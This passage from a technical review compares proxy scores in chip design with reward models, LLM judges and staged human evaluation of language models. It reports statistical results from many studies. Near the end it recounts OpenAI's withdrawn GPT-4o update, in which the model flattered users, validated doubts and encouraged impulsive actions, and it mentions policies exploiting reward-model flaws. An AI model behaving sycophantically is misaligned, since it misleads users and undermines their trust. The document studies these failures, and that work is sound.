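Pairwise accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, and the researchers report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. The rho for ranking whole language models, though high, had almost no predictive value. An older benchmark, RewardBench, correlated negatively with the ratings, but the researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which restricts the range of those scores.

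With a sample of only nine, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many metrics, and the highest correlation found in such a comparison tends to overstate the true one.

Malik and colleagues studied best-of-N with a much larger sample of 113 reward models, and used each one to choose among 16 answers per prompt. The RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven other tests. They could test so many models because every model scored the same stored answers and no policy needed training.

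They also trained 17 policies with proximal policy optimisation, all from the same version of Tulu 3 8B. That starting model averaged 54.1 on their final tests.

| Reward models used for training | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same family, very low benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
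| Different starting model or different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Over all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and final result is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without one reward model that has a benchmark score of 6.1. Among the 14 reward models that a developer might seriously consider (those in the first and last rows), Kendall's tau is −0.62. The policy trained with the reward model that had the highest benchmark score finished at 54.5, barely above where it started.

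The comparison behind the negative figure is confounded in the same way as the comparison of six chip layouts from six placers, so the figure doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. Reward models built from a different starting model, or with different prompts, happened to score well on the benchmark and badly in training. Among the nine well-matched reward models, tau is −0.25, but their policies finished within 1.2 points of one another, so there was little difference to predict. For best-of-N with the same nine reward models, tau is +0.47.

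Work from 2026 has also mostly found weak links between reward models' benchmark scores and the behaviour of policies trained with them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before naming the better answer. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When the researchers trained the same policy with each, it kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed even as its reward rose.

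RRM-32B picked the right answer for the wrong reason more often than Qwen3-14B did. On one benchmark, the stated reasons failed to match a reference explanation in 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues therefore counted a choice as correct only if the reasons matched too. This stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

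That contrast depends heavily on a single run, the one that collapsed. Across the six other reward models in the paper's results table, the policies' results have a correlation of 0.81 with ordinary accuracy on the same benchmark and 0.90 with the stricter score. Checking the reasons may well help identify a reward model that will fail badly, but six or seven models are too few to show how much it helps otherwise.

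Two specialised benchmarks differ in how well their scores predict downstream results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a Spearman's rho of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with training results, and the two rival benchmarks did worse. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, has a rho of 0.70 with best-of-N results, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2. But PRMB's best-of-N results were scored automatically by how closely the chosen reply resembled a reference reply, and no person judged whether the reply was good.

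### Accurate scores that barely vary

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but training also uses the distances between them. Proximal policy optimisation and related methods raise or lower an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score is above or below the policy's average. If a policy's usual answers all score close to that average, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

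Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, calculated over the answers that one policy writes to one prompt:

reward variance = average of (score − mean score)²

Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and a reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The variance of these scores is 0.107. A second reward model ranks the answers identically but scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, so its variance is 1,600 times smaller. The researchers prove a lower limit on how long training takes to raise true quality by a given amount. This limit grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so it is about twelve times higher for the second reward model.

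Multiplying the second model's scores by 40 would fix the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Low variance then means that a reward model separates this policy's answers poorly, not just that its scores are small.

Their main experiment used a strong existing reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences and varied how many of the training pairs came from the policy. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, along with the true reward.

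| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training with one of the imperfect reward models raised true quality more than training with the true reward did.

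These correlations rest on very few reward models, and the squeezed one was made to demonstrate the effect. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy need not correlate negatively in other collections of reward models. Low variance slows training, but accuracy matters more as training goes on, because true quality levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and may then fall.

Some reward-model errors may help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove in a simplified setting that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers if it already writes them often. A reward model that scores those answers too low pushes the policy past them. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes have little effect. Shang and colleagues used these results to define accuracy measures that weight each error by how much it harms training. These measures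 usually correlated better with training results than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Forecasting the gain in human ratings

A developer can't tell from a reward model's accuracy how much people will like the optimised answers. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (October 2026), Choi, Nam and Lee proposed a way to estimate this before any optimisation.

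The method needs a pool of texts with a proxy score for each and ratings from at least two people. It represents optimisation as a change in how often each text appears. A text with proxy score r gets a weight proportional to e^(t × r), and raising t shifts the weight towards high scorers. Under ideal conditions, training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty has the same effect. The strength of the optimisation, d, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and equal weights. For small d, the gain in the average human rating is approximately:

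gain = A × √d + B × d

Let z be a text's proxy score in standard deviations from the mean, and j its human rating minus the mean rating. Then:

A = √2 × average(j × z)

B = average(j × z²) − ⅔ × average(j × z) × average(z³)

A is the ordinary correlation between proxy and rating, multiplied by √2 and by the standard deviation of the ratings. B describes how the gain curves as optimisation gets stronger. When A is positive and B is negative, the gain has begun to level off. If the correlation is 0.5, the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, and B is −0.3, then A is 0.71 and the forecast at d = 0.10 is 0.22 − 0.03 = 0.19 points.

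One of the test collections, SummEval, contains 1,600 machine-written summaries, each with several human ratings. In one test, a single rater's scores served as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores as the verdict. In another, the language model GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 480 of the summaries (30 per cent) and forecast the gain on the rest. They repeated this with 50 random splits and did the same for translations and short stories.

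| Texts and proxy | Actual gain at d = 0.10 | Average error of forecast | Error using A alone | Error using rater agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Translations, one human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, one human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The average error was between 4 and 17 per cent of the actual gain. The forecasts in the last column use only the spread of the human ratings and of the proxy scores, and for GPT-4o their error was more than twice the actual gain. Consistent ratings make human judgement measurable, but they don't show whether the proxy tracks it. Some standard curve-fitting methods forecast the gain about as well as the formula did with the same data.

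The main limitation is that the optimisation has to be mild. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, d = 0.10 raises their average by only 0.45 standard deviations. Even choosing the better of two answers corresponds to d = 0.19, and choosing the best of 16 corresponds to d = 1.84. Four of the 2,101 best-of-N settings the researchers examined fell within the range where they had tested the formula.

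In a harder test, Choi and colleagues actually trained a small policy with DPO, using a second reward model in place of human raters. The gain was 0.021, about half of what the ideal reweighting would have given. The forecast was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.021 for predicting no gain at all. The method therefore looks useful for deciding whether a proxy is worth a cautious trial, but it can't yet predict the outcome of a training run.

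### Calibration among the highest-scored answers

Best-of-N with a large N depends almost entirely on a reward model's highest scores. With 64 answers, the chosen answer comes from the top 1 per cent of the score distribution about half the time. A benchmark that averages over all answers can easily miss a fault among the top scores.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, another study from October 2026, looked at this region directly. They rank the answers to a prompt by score and define Q(u) as the average true quality at position u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The average quality of the best-of-N winner is then:

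V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

The factor N × u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's position, which moves towards 1 as N grows. An example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Position by score | Share of all answers | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 50% | 30% |
| Next 45 per cent | 45% | 60% |
| Top 5 per cent | 5% | 20% |

A randomly chosen answer is correct 43 per cent of the time. The highest-scoring of four answers is correct 51 per cent of the time, because it usually comes from the middle row. The highest-scoring of 64 comes from the top row 96 per cent of the time and is correct only about 22 per cent of the time. Yet this reward model ranks right answers above wrong ones in 61 per cent of pairs (counting ties as half), which is close to what many real reward models achieve.

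Gui and colleagues look for such faults by calculating the tail excess, which is the average quality of the top-scoring answers minus the average quality of all answers. In the example, the tail excess of the top 5 per cent is 20 − 43 = −23 percentage points. A negative value means that the top-scoring answers are worse, on average, than answers picked at random.

They applied this to the stored answers from the 2024 benchmark by Frick and colleagues, which has 32 answers to each prompt, and treated the four highest-scoring answers as the tail. Of the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five subjects, six had a negative tail excess, all in the Python tasks. The program that InternLM2-7B scored highest out of 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than a random one. With Eurus-RM-7B, the higher-scoring of two programs was correct more often than a random pick, but the share of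 correct top-scoring programs fell by 6 percentage points as the number of programs rose from two to 32.

The researchers then used half of the prompts in each case to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. Both the tail excess and ordinary ranking accuracy were very good at identifying the few cases where a limit helped. Given a case where it helped and one where it didn't, the tail excess ranked them correctly 98 per cent of the time and ranking accuracy 97 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. But the tail excess does add information about which values of N are risky. Across all 65 cases, the limits raised the share of correct answers by 0.85 percentage points, though in the six problem cases the gain was about 9 points.

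So a fault at the very top seems uncommon, at least in tasks with checkable answers and for N up to 32. The study doesn't show whether it is equally uncommon in advice or creative writing, where people have to judge the responses.

### Adapting the rules of the chip studies

The chip-design rule of comparing layouts of a single circuit carries over to reward models with little change, as comparing answers to a single prompt. Even recent work doesn't always follow it. In their main tests, Choi and colleagues reweight the whole pool of texts at once, so part of the gain could come from favouring source articles that are easier to summarise rather than from better summaries of the same article.

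Developers should check a chip-design proxy on layouts from the region that the placer reaches, and a reward model on answers from the policy that it will train. Of the five reward models that Razin and colleagues trained, the one whose training data included none of the policy's answers was the most accurate on the existing dataset and the least accurate on the policy's own answers.

Testing a reward model on several policies matters more than testing a placer's proxy on several circuits, because developers often download a reward model built by someone else for a different policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed from policy to policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to score text from their own starting model somewhat higher than other reward models do, so a test that uses answers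 from only one source can unfairly favour some reward models.

Any report on best-of-N should also include how often the top-scoring candidate is really the best, a measure that was also useful for chip placers. For training, the report should add reward variance, because the spacing of scores matters as well as their order. The chip studies could largely ignore spacing, since a designer who sends the best-scoring layout to routing needs only the order.

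Researchers who study training also need to report when they measured the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two reward models that reason before they judge, one trained for the task and one not. The policy trained with the first reached a peak rating of 803, but by step 460 it had dropped to 501, below the other policy's 542. A developer's choice of reward model would therefore depend on when they planned to stop training.

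The largest change from chip design is in the units. A nanosecond of slack means the same thing on every layout, but one point on a reward model has no fixed meaning, and people rate summaries and translations on different scales. Researchers can instead report the share of correct answers, the rise in ratings on a stated scale, or how often people prefer one policy's answers to another's. These measures are meaningful within a task, but none provides a common unit of quality.

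The nearest substitute is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives. A reward model is well calibrated if its 80 per cent predictions come true 80 per cent of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) applies a version of this test to reward models on RewardBench 2 and finds that the well-calibrated ones tend to be accurate too, though ranking the models by calibration gives a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated probability measures how reliably people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. The probability would be the same whether nine readers in ten rejected an answer for a spelling mistake or for a dangerous dosage error.

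## Checking in stages and choosing which stage to pay for

A chip design flow produces several measurements between the millisecond score and the finished layout, each slower than the one before, and a design team can drop weak candidates at any of them. The savings depend on finding an early measurement that ranks layouts much as the finished design does. Chen and Han found a stage in chip design where the ranking suddenly becomes reliable. For language models, the evidence is scattered across many small studies and does not yet point to such a stage.

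### Filtering before the exact tools run

Hu and Kahng (2023), in *The Inevitability of AI Infusion Into Design Closure and Signoff*, describe how chip teams can use a fast learned model to separate the parts of a design that look safe from the parts at risk of failing. Engineers then run the exact, factory-approved tools on the risky parts. If the model flags a part that is actually fine, the exact tool clears it after some extra computing. Missing a fault is worse, because the fault turns up at signoff and the design has to go back for repairs.

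Each stage also determines something that had to be estimated in earlier stages. The table combines Hu and Kahng's account with the one in *LaMPlace* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a placer that learns from later stages.

| Stage | What the team can now measure | What it still has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Macro placement | HPWL between macros | Anything that depends on the standard cells |
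| Standard-cell placement | HPWL of the whole circuit, rough timing | Clock arrival times, detours |
| Clock tree | When the clock reaches each storage element | Detours |
| Global routing | Which regions each wire crosses, and how crowded they are | Exact paths and neighbouring wires |
| Detailed routing and extraction | Resistance and capacitance of every wire | Timing at corners not yet analysed |
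| Signoff | Timing at hundreds of corners | How the manufactured chip behaves |

Some faults, such as crosstalk, appear late because they depend on where the wires run. When two wires run side by side, a signal switching on one disturbs the signal on the other and can delay it, and nobody knows which wires will be neighbours until the router has drawn them. Hu and Kahng report a model that predicts crosstalk problems from the placement alone. On a set of academic test circuits, it ranks a net with a crosstalk problem above one without 99 per cent of the time.

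Another model Hu and Kahng describe uses linear regression to predict the timing at the remaining corners from the timing at a few. This works because the same physics governs a path's delay at every corner, and it saves a lot of time over months of repeated analysis. But they insist that it cannot replace the final run, in which the design has to pass at every corner. Predictors make errors and may fail on a new design, and the contract between a chip company and its factory depends on approved tools. Chip engineers use a filter to decide what to look at first, and they still run the exact tools on everything before manufacture.

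### Where fidelity jumps in the design flow

Chen and Han tested which stage is worth running. They took ten circuits from ChiPBench and made 20 layouts of each with the macro placer built into OpenROAD, an open-source design flow. They varied the placer's six settings, one at a time and in combination, to get different layouts. They ran all 200 layouts through detailed routing, recorded the timing at every stage, and compared each stage's ranking with the final ranking by worst negative slack (WNS).

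| Measurement | Average Spearman's rho with final WNS | Lowest of ten circuits | Highest of ten circuits | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | −0.21 | 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock tree | 0.05 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock tree | 0.38 | −0.31 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 by definition | | | 3.7 |

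Two unrelated rankings of 20 layouts would have a rho between about −0.45 and 0.45 in 19 cases out of 20. Every HPWL result and every result from before the clock tree falls inside that range. Timing results after the clock tree fall outside it on five circuits, and those after global routing fall outside it on all ten.

Run time rises gradually up to global routing, but fidelity jumps at that stage. Going from the clock tree to global routing takes about four more minutes per layout and raises the average rho from 0.38 to 0.86. Closing the remaining gap with detailed routing takes another three and a half hours. The jump probably occurs because global routing is the first stage to show which wires must go around a crowded region, and those detours account for much of the delay.

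Rho after the clock tree varied widely between circuits, which the averages don't show. On one part of the BlackParrot processor, timing at that stage had a rho of 0.83, slightly better than the 0.80 after global routing. On an Ethernet controller, rho after the clock tree was −0.31. A team that tested only the BlackParrot circuit would have concluded that it could stop checking at the clock tree, and would have been badly wrong about the Ethernet controller.

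The result is also relevant to the AlphaChip dispute. In Chen and Han's flow, timing measured after global routing preserves most of the final ranking, which makes Google's choice to measure at that stage look more reasonable. But Google used a different flow and technology, and Chen and Han did not study the repairs that follow routing.

### What an early filter is worth

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of stage matters. Suppose a team has about 100 hours of machine time for one circuit. It can run every layout through the full flow, or it can spend about 60 hours on an early measurement and finish only the ten layouts that score best on it. The last column assumes normally distributed scores and uses Chen and Han's average correlations.

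| Early measurement | Layouts measured early | Layouts finished | Expected quality of the best finished layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27 | 2.0 standard deviations above the mean |
| Timing before the clock tree | 750 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Timing after the clock tree | 430 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Timing after global routing | 300 | 10 | 2.8 |

Filtering before the clock tree is worse than not filtering. The team examines 750 layouts, but it picks its ten finalists almost at random and has less of its budget left to finish layouts. Filtering after global routing comes close to the 2.9 the team would get by finishing all 300 layouts, which would take more than 1,100 hours.

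Early measurements can also serve as training data for a faster proxy. Chen and Han trained a neural network to predict timing from a layout and varied only the stage that supplied the training labels (the measured results the network learns to reproduce).

| Source of training labels | Kendall's tau for WNS |
|---|---|
| Before the clock tree | 0.13 |
| After the clock tree | 0.16 |
| After global routing | 0.31 |
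| After detailed routing | 0.34 |

The jump falls at the same stage. It also appears in a simpler predictor that uses only the macros. That predictor's tau rises from 0.08 with labels from before the clock tree to 0.18 with labels from after global routing. The last step, from 0.31 to 0.34, is about as large as the variation between training runs, and its labels take much longer to collect. Chen and Han collected 5,000 labels after global routing in about 63 hours on 16 parallel processes. Collecting as many after detailed routing would have taken about seven weeks.

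The four values of tau are more useful for comparing stages than for measuring the predictor's accuracy, because the paper also reports an average tau of 0.58 for the finished predictor on held-out layouts from five test circuits. None of the four shows how accurate the predictor remains once a placer starts to optimise its score.

Earlier work had not compared the stages in this way. Geng and colleagues say they trained their predictor on results from later stages, including routing, but according to Chen and Han, its main timing labels came from an analysis done before the clock tree was built. If Chen and Han are right, the predictor learned largely from the measurement that ranked final timing hardly better than chance.

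Chen and Han's study is limited to one placer, one 45-nanometre cell library and 20 settings per circuit, chosen as a planned sweep rather than a random sample. They leave a repeat with a different placer to future work. The jump is hard to dismiss because it is consistent across ten circuits, but a team with other tools should check where the jump occurs with those tools. Twenty finished layouts per circuit would be enough for a first look.

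### A similar sequence for language models

A developer of language models can arrange checks in a similar order. A reward model comes first, then a stronger language model acting as a judge, then a paid crowd worker, then an expert with time and tools. The last check is what happens to people who use the answers.

Expert labels can cost far more than a model's judgements. *JudgeLM* (2023) puts the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 judgements at about $4,000, or 4 cents each, at the prices of the time. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that labelling by cancer specialists costs up to $500 an hour and that some tasks take several hours. At $500 an hour, a verdict that takes a specialist two hours costs about as much as 25,000 GPT-4 judgements.

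Accuracy rises much less steadily. On the Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues collected, replacing the best reward model with a panel of language-model judges raised agreement by only two percentage points.

The next stage of checking can even be worse than the one before it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how trained human coders, language models and crowd workers labelled texts. The models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. Crowd workers agreed with the coders less, although that comparison covered only 20 texts for each task.

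The majority vote of a group of crowd workers agrees more closely with an expert than individual workers do. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) measured this on German comments that might contain hate speech, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of crowd workers had an average kappa of 0.47. An expert had an average kappa of 0.65 with individual workers and 0.73 with their majority vote, and agreed with the majority on 88.3 per cent of 120 comments. When the crowd was unanimous, the expert agreed with it 96.3 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore accept unanimous votes and pay an expert to check only the split ones, much as chip teams use the exact tools for doubtful parts.

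Some studies compare judges directly with experts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a language model to classify how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. In labeling what happened to the disputed claim, the judge and an expert agreed with a kappa of 0.52, and two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.54. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), which studied long answers to clinical questions, the judge agreed with experts on correctness and relevance about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The study still recommends the judge only as a supplement where expert time is short.

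Figures like these do not show that the judge is as good as an expert. If two experts agree at only 0.54, the label may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently, and such low agreement makes raters of different quality look alike. The judge may also systematically favour, for example, longer answers, while two experts may differ only on close calls. *Thomson* (2026) points out that inconsistent expert labels make both the reference answers and the test of the judge unreliable, and therefore recommends checking the written guidelines for ambiguities before any expert starts work.

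Expert panels are also hard to keep together. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess answers to executives' decision problems, warns that another panel would produce different numbers. Adding newer models becomes infeasible once the original experts are unavailable. A chip team, by contrast, can rerun last year's routing tool on a new layout at any time.

None of these studies shows a jump like the one at global routing. They cover different tasks and use different measures, and none applies every check, up to observed outcomes, to the same answers. A closer equivalent of Chen and Han's study would collect 20 answers from one policy to each of ten prompts, score all 200 with every check, and compare each check's ranking with the verdict of experts who had time to look things up. One expert opinion on each answer would cost $100,000 in total, at one hour per answer and $500 an hour.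 Expert time costs less in most subjects than in oncology, so a large developer could afford this for the few kinds of question that matter most to it.

Even then, the two sequences would differ, because each stage of a chip flow refines an estimate of the same quantity, the delay of a signal. A crowd worker, an expert and a satisfied user may be judging different things, and a later judgment is not always closer to the truth.

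### Many judges with the same faults

Machine judgements cost so little that a developer can try to improve accuracy by using many judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested this approach. The judges decided how two short texts relate, for example whether one follows from the other, in three collections where many people had labelled every item. The whole panel matched the distribution of human labels about as closely as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn human labels per item would in the three collections.

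The panel is worth so little because its members make the same mistakes. If c is the average covariance between two judges' errors, divided by the average variance of one judge's errors, then averaging m judges leaves this share of a single judge's variance:

remaining share = 1/m + (1 − 1/m) × c

If the judges were independent, c would be 0 and 32 of them would leave 3 per cent. In the first collection c was about 0.42, so 32 judges left 44 per cent and an unlimited number would still leave 42 per cent. When they include errors that are constant over all items, Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited panel would be worth 2.4 human labels there instead of 2.3.

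Choosing less similar judges for a panel helps somewhat. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate but less similar ones raised the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and slightly raised its accuracy. But a developer still needs a different kind of check to find the errors the judges share.

### Correcting many cheap scores with a few human labels

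Human labels do not have to replace the cheap scores. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a policy's answers careful readers would accept. People label a random sample of n answers. A judge scores those n and another N that nobody has labelled. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources, and *PPI++* (2023) gives this version of the estimator for an average:

estimate = average human label on the n + λ × (average judge score on the N − average judge score on the n)

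Suppose people accept 60 of 100 labelled answers, while the judge accepts 74 per cent of the same 100 and 70 per cent of 900 others. The judge is too generous, but this cancels out because the estimate uses only the difference between the judge's two averages. That difference suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly better answers than the rest. With λ = 1 the estimate is 60 + (70 − 74) = 56 per cent, and with λ = 0.5 it is 58 per cent.

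The weight λ controls how far the developer trusts the judge. The best value is:

λ = covariance(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × variance(judge))

If the judge's scores have nothing to do with the human labels, λ is zero and the estimate falls back on the human average. When N is very large, the judge's average on the N is almost exact, and the remaining noise comes from the labelled sample:

variance = (variance(human) − 2λ × covariance + λ² × variance(judge)) / n

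Putting in the best λ reduces this to:

variance = variance(human) / n × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between human labels and judge scores across individual answers. The factor 1 − ρ² makes n labels equivalent to n / (1 − ρ²) labels. Each label therefore counts for about 5.3 when ρ = 0.9 (a factor of 0.19), but only about 1.1 when ρ = 0.3 (a factor of 0.91).

A limited supply of answers reduces the gain. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula for this case, where "total" counts the labelled and unlabelled answers together:

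effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/total))

| Correlation ρ | Variance factor | 100 labels, unlimited judge scores | 100 labels, 1,000 answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | worth 526 | worth 369 |
| 0.63 | 0.60 | worth 166 | worth 156 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | worth 133 | worth 129 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | worth 110 | worth 109 |

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and advises against using one below 0.2. The method also requires that the labelled answers be a random sample and that the developer tune the judge on other answers. Each system under test should have at least 30 human labels.

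The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, statistical tests on raw judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often describe as almost perfect. A plausible explanation is that when a judge's scores have little random noise, even a small, constant bias looks statistically significant.

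In practice the savings have been modest. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) estimated how often people prefer one language model to another, using reward models and language-model judges to reduce the number of human labels needed. The share of labels saved equals the squared correlation, ρ². It reached 12.2 per cent with an existing evaluator (ρ = 0.35) and 24.8 per cent after further training on human choices (ρ = 0.50). Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used the same kind of correction with much cruder automatic scores in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, and cut costs by 7 to 13 per cent.

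Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses. In their experiments, savings were larger only when strong models judged much weaker ones. A developer testing a new model that is better than any available judge should therefore expect to need at least half as many human labels as they would without a judge.

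Dorner and colleagues also show that the agreement rate is the wrong measure of a judge's usefulness. If 90 per cent of a policy's answers are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90 per cent of the time. But its scores never vary, so they give no information about which answers are acceptable and don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

The correction applies to averages and doesn't change individual scores. A developer can use it to check whether a new policy is better than the old one, but it doesn't help best-of-N choose among 16 answers or stop training from exploiting a flaw in the reward model. It probably suits language models better than layouts because a developer releases a policy that will write millions of answers and needs to know how good they are on average, whereas a chip team manufactures one layout and needs the verdict on that layout.

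### Choosing which answers people check

Automatic scores can also guide which answers people label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared this use with the correction. They took collections in which people had already judged every item, hid the judgements, and revealed only those each method selected. This let them measure each method's error exactly.

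Their simplest method sorts the answers into ten groups by score, draws human labels from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the results, weighting each group by its size. In their main tests, adding the best fixed correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference lowered the squared error by only another 1.00 to 5.27 per cent. The two methods use much of the same information, but sorting does not require the developer to estimate λ.

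One could go further and collect most of the labels on answers where the judge seems unsure. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for deciding, answer by answer, whether to pay for the expensive rater. The rules apply to any pair of checks, such as a small and a large judge. The gain depends on how much the expensive ratings vary, how large the cheap rater's errors are, and whether those errors are concentrated on some answers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) likewise recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of evaluation where the judge predicts them poorly, and shows how to calculate the number needed.

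Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling sometimes brought larger gains than the correction, but sometimes increased the error. The error increased because the method collected too few labels where the judge was confident but people disagreed. Researchers can use a first round of human labels to find where people's labels vary. On one collection, a cautious version of this approach reduced the error for 17 of 19 systems, but it helped in only one of eight tests on human preferences. Even in the successful collection, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 88 to 94 per cent of the time.

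Chip teams run the same risk when a predictor marks part of a design as safe, but signoff checks that part anyway. Language model developers have no final check that covers every answer. They should therefore always have people label some of the answers that the proxy score rates as safe. Sampling in proportion to group size includes these answers automatically.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

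A sequence of checks also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

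The company used four kinds of check. Automated tests on stored questions measured personality, general usefulness, and skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff talked to the model at length in sessions they called "vibe checks". Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could cause. Finally, a small share of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

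The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

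The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The favourable A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly measured the same in-the-moment approval that training had rewarded. Like the 32 judges with shared errors, the test was unlikely to reveal a fault it shared with the training signal. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

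Only the expert testers noticed the problem, and theirs was the only check that didn't produce a number. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add tests for sycophancy. In chip design, signoff already overrides earlier checks, so a layout that fails it goes back however good its earlier scores were.

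OpenAI wrote this account a week after the release. It omits how many testers had doubts, how large the A/B test was, and how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. Without that last figure, nobody outside the company can judge how much weight a vague doubt deserves. OpenAI could find out by running a correlation study of its expert testers, recording their verdicts before each release and comparing them with what users experience afterwards.

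## What happens when an optimiser pushes on the score

A correlation study usually scores candidates that nobody picked for their scores. An optimiser uses the same proxy to find candidates that score far higher, and the correlation may not hold among those. Picking high scores favours candidates that the proxy overrates. As the search continues, it also reaches candidates unlike any used to fit or test the proxy.

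### Choosing a high score also chooses errors

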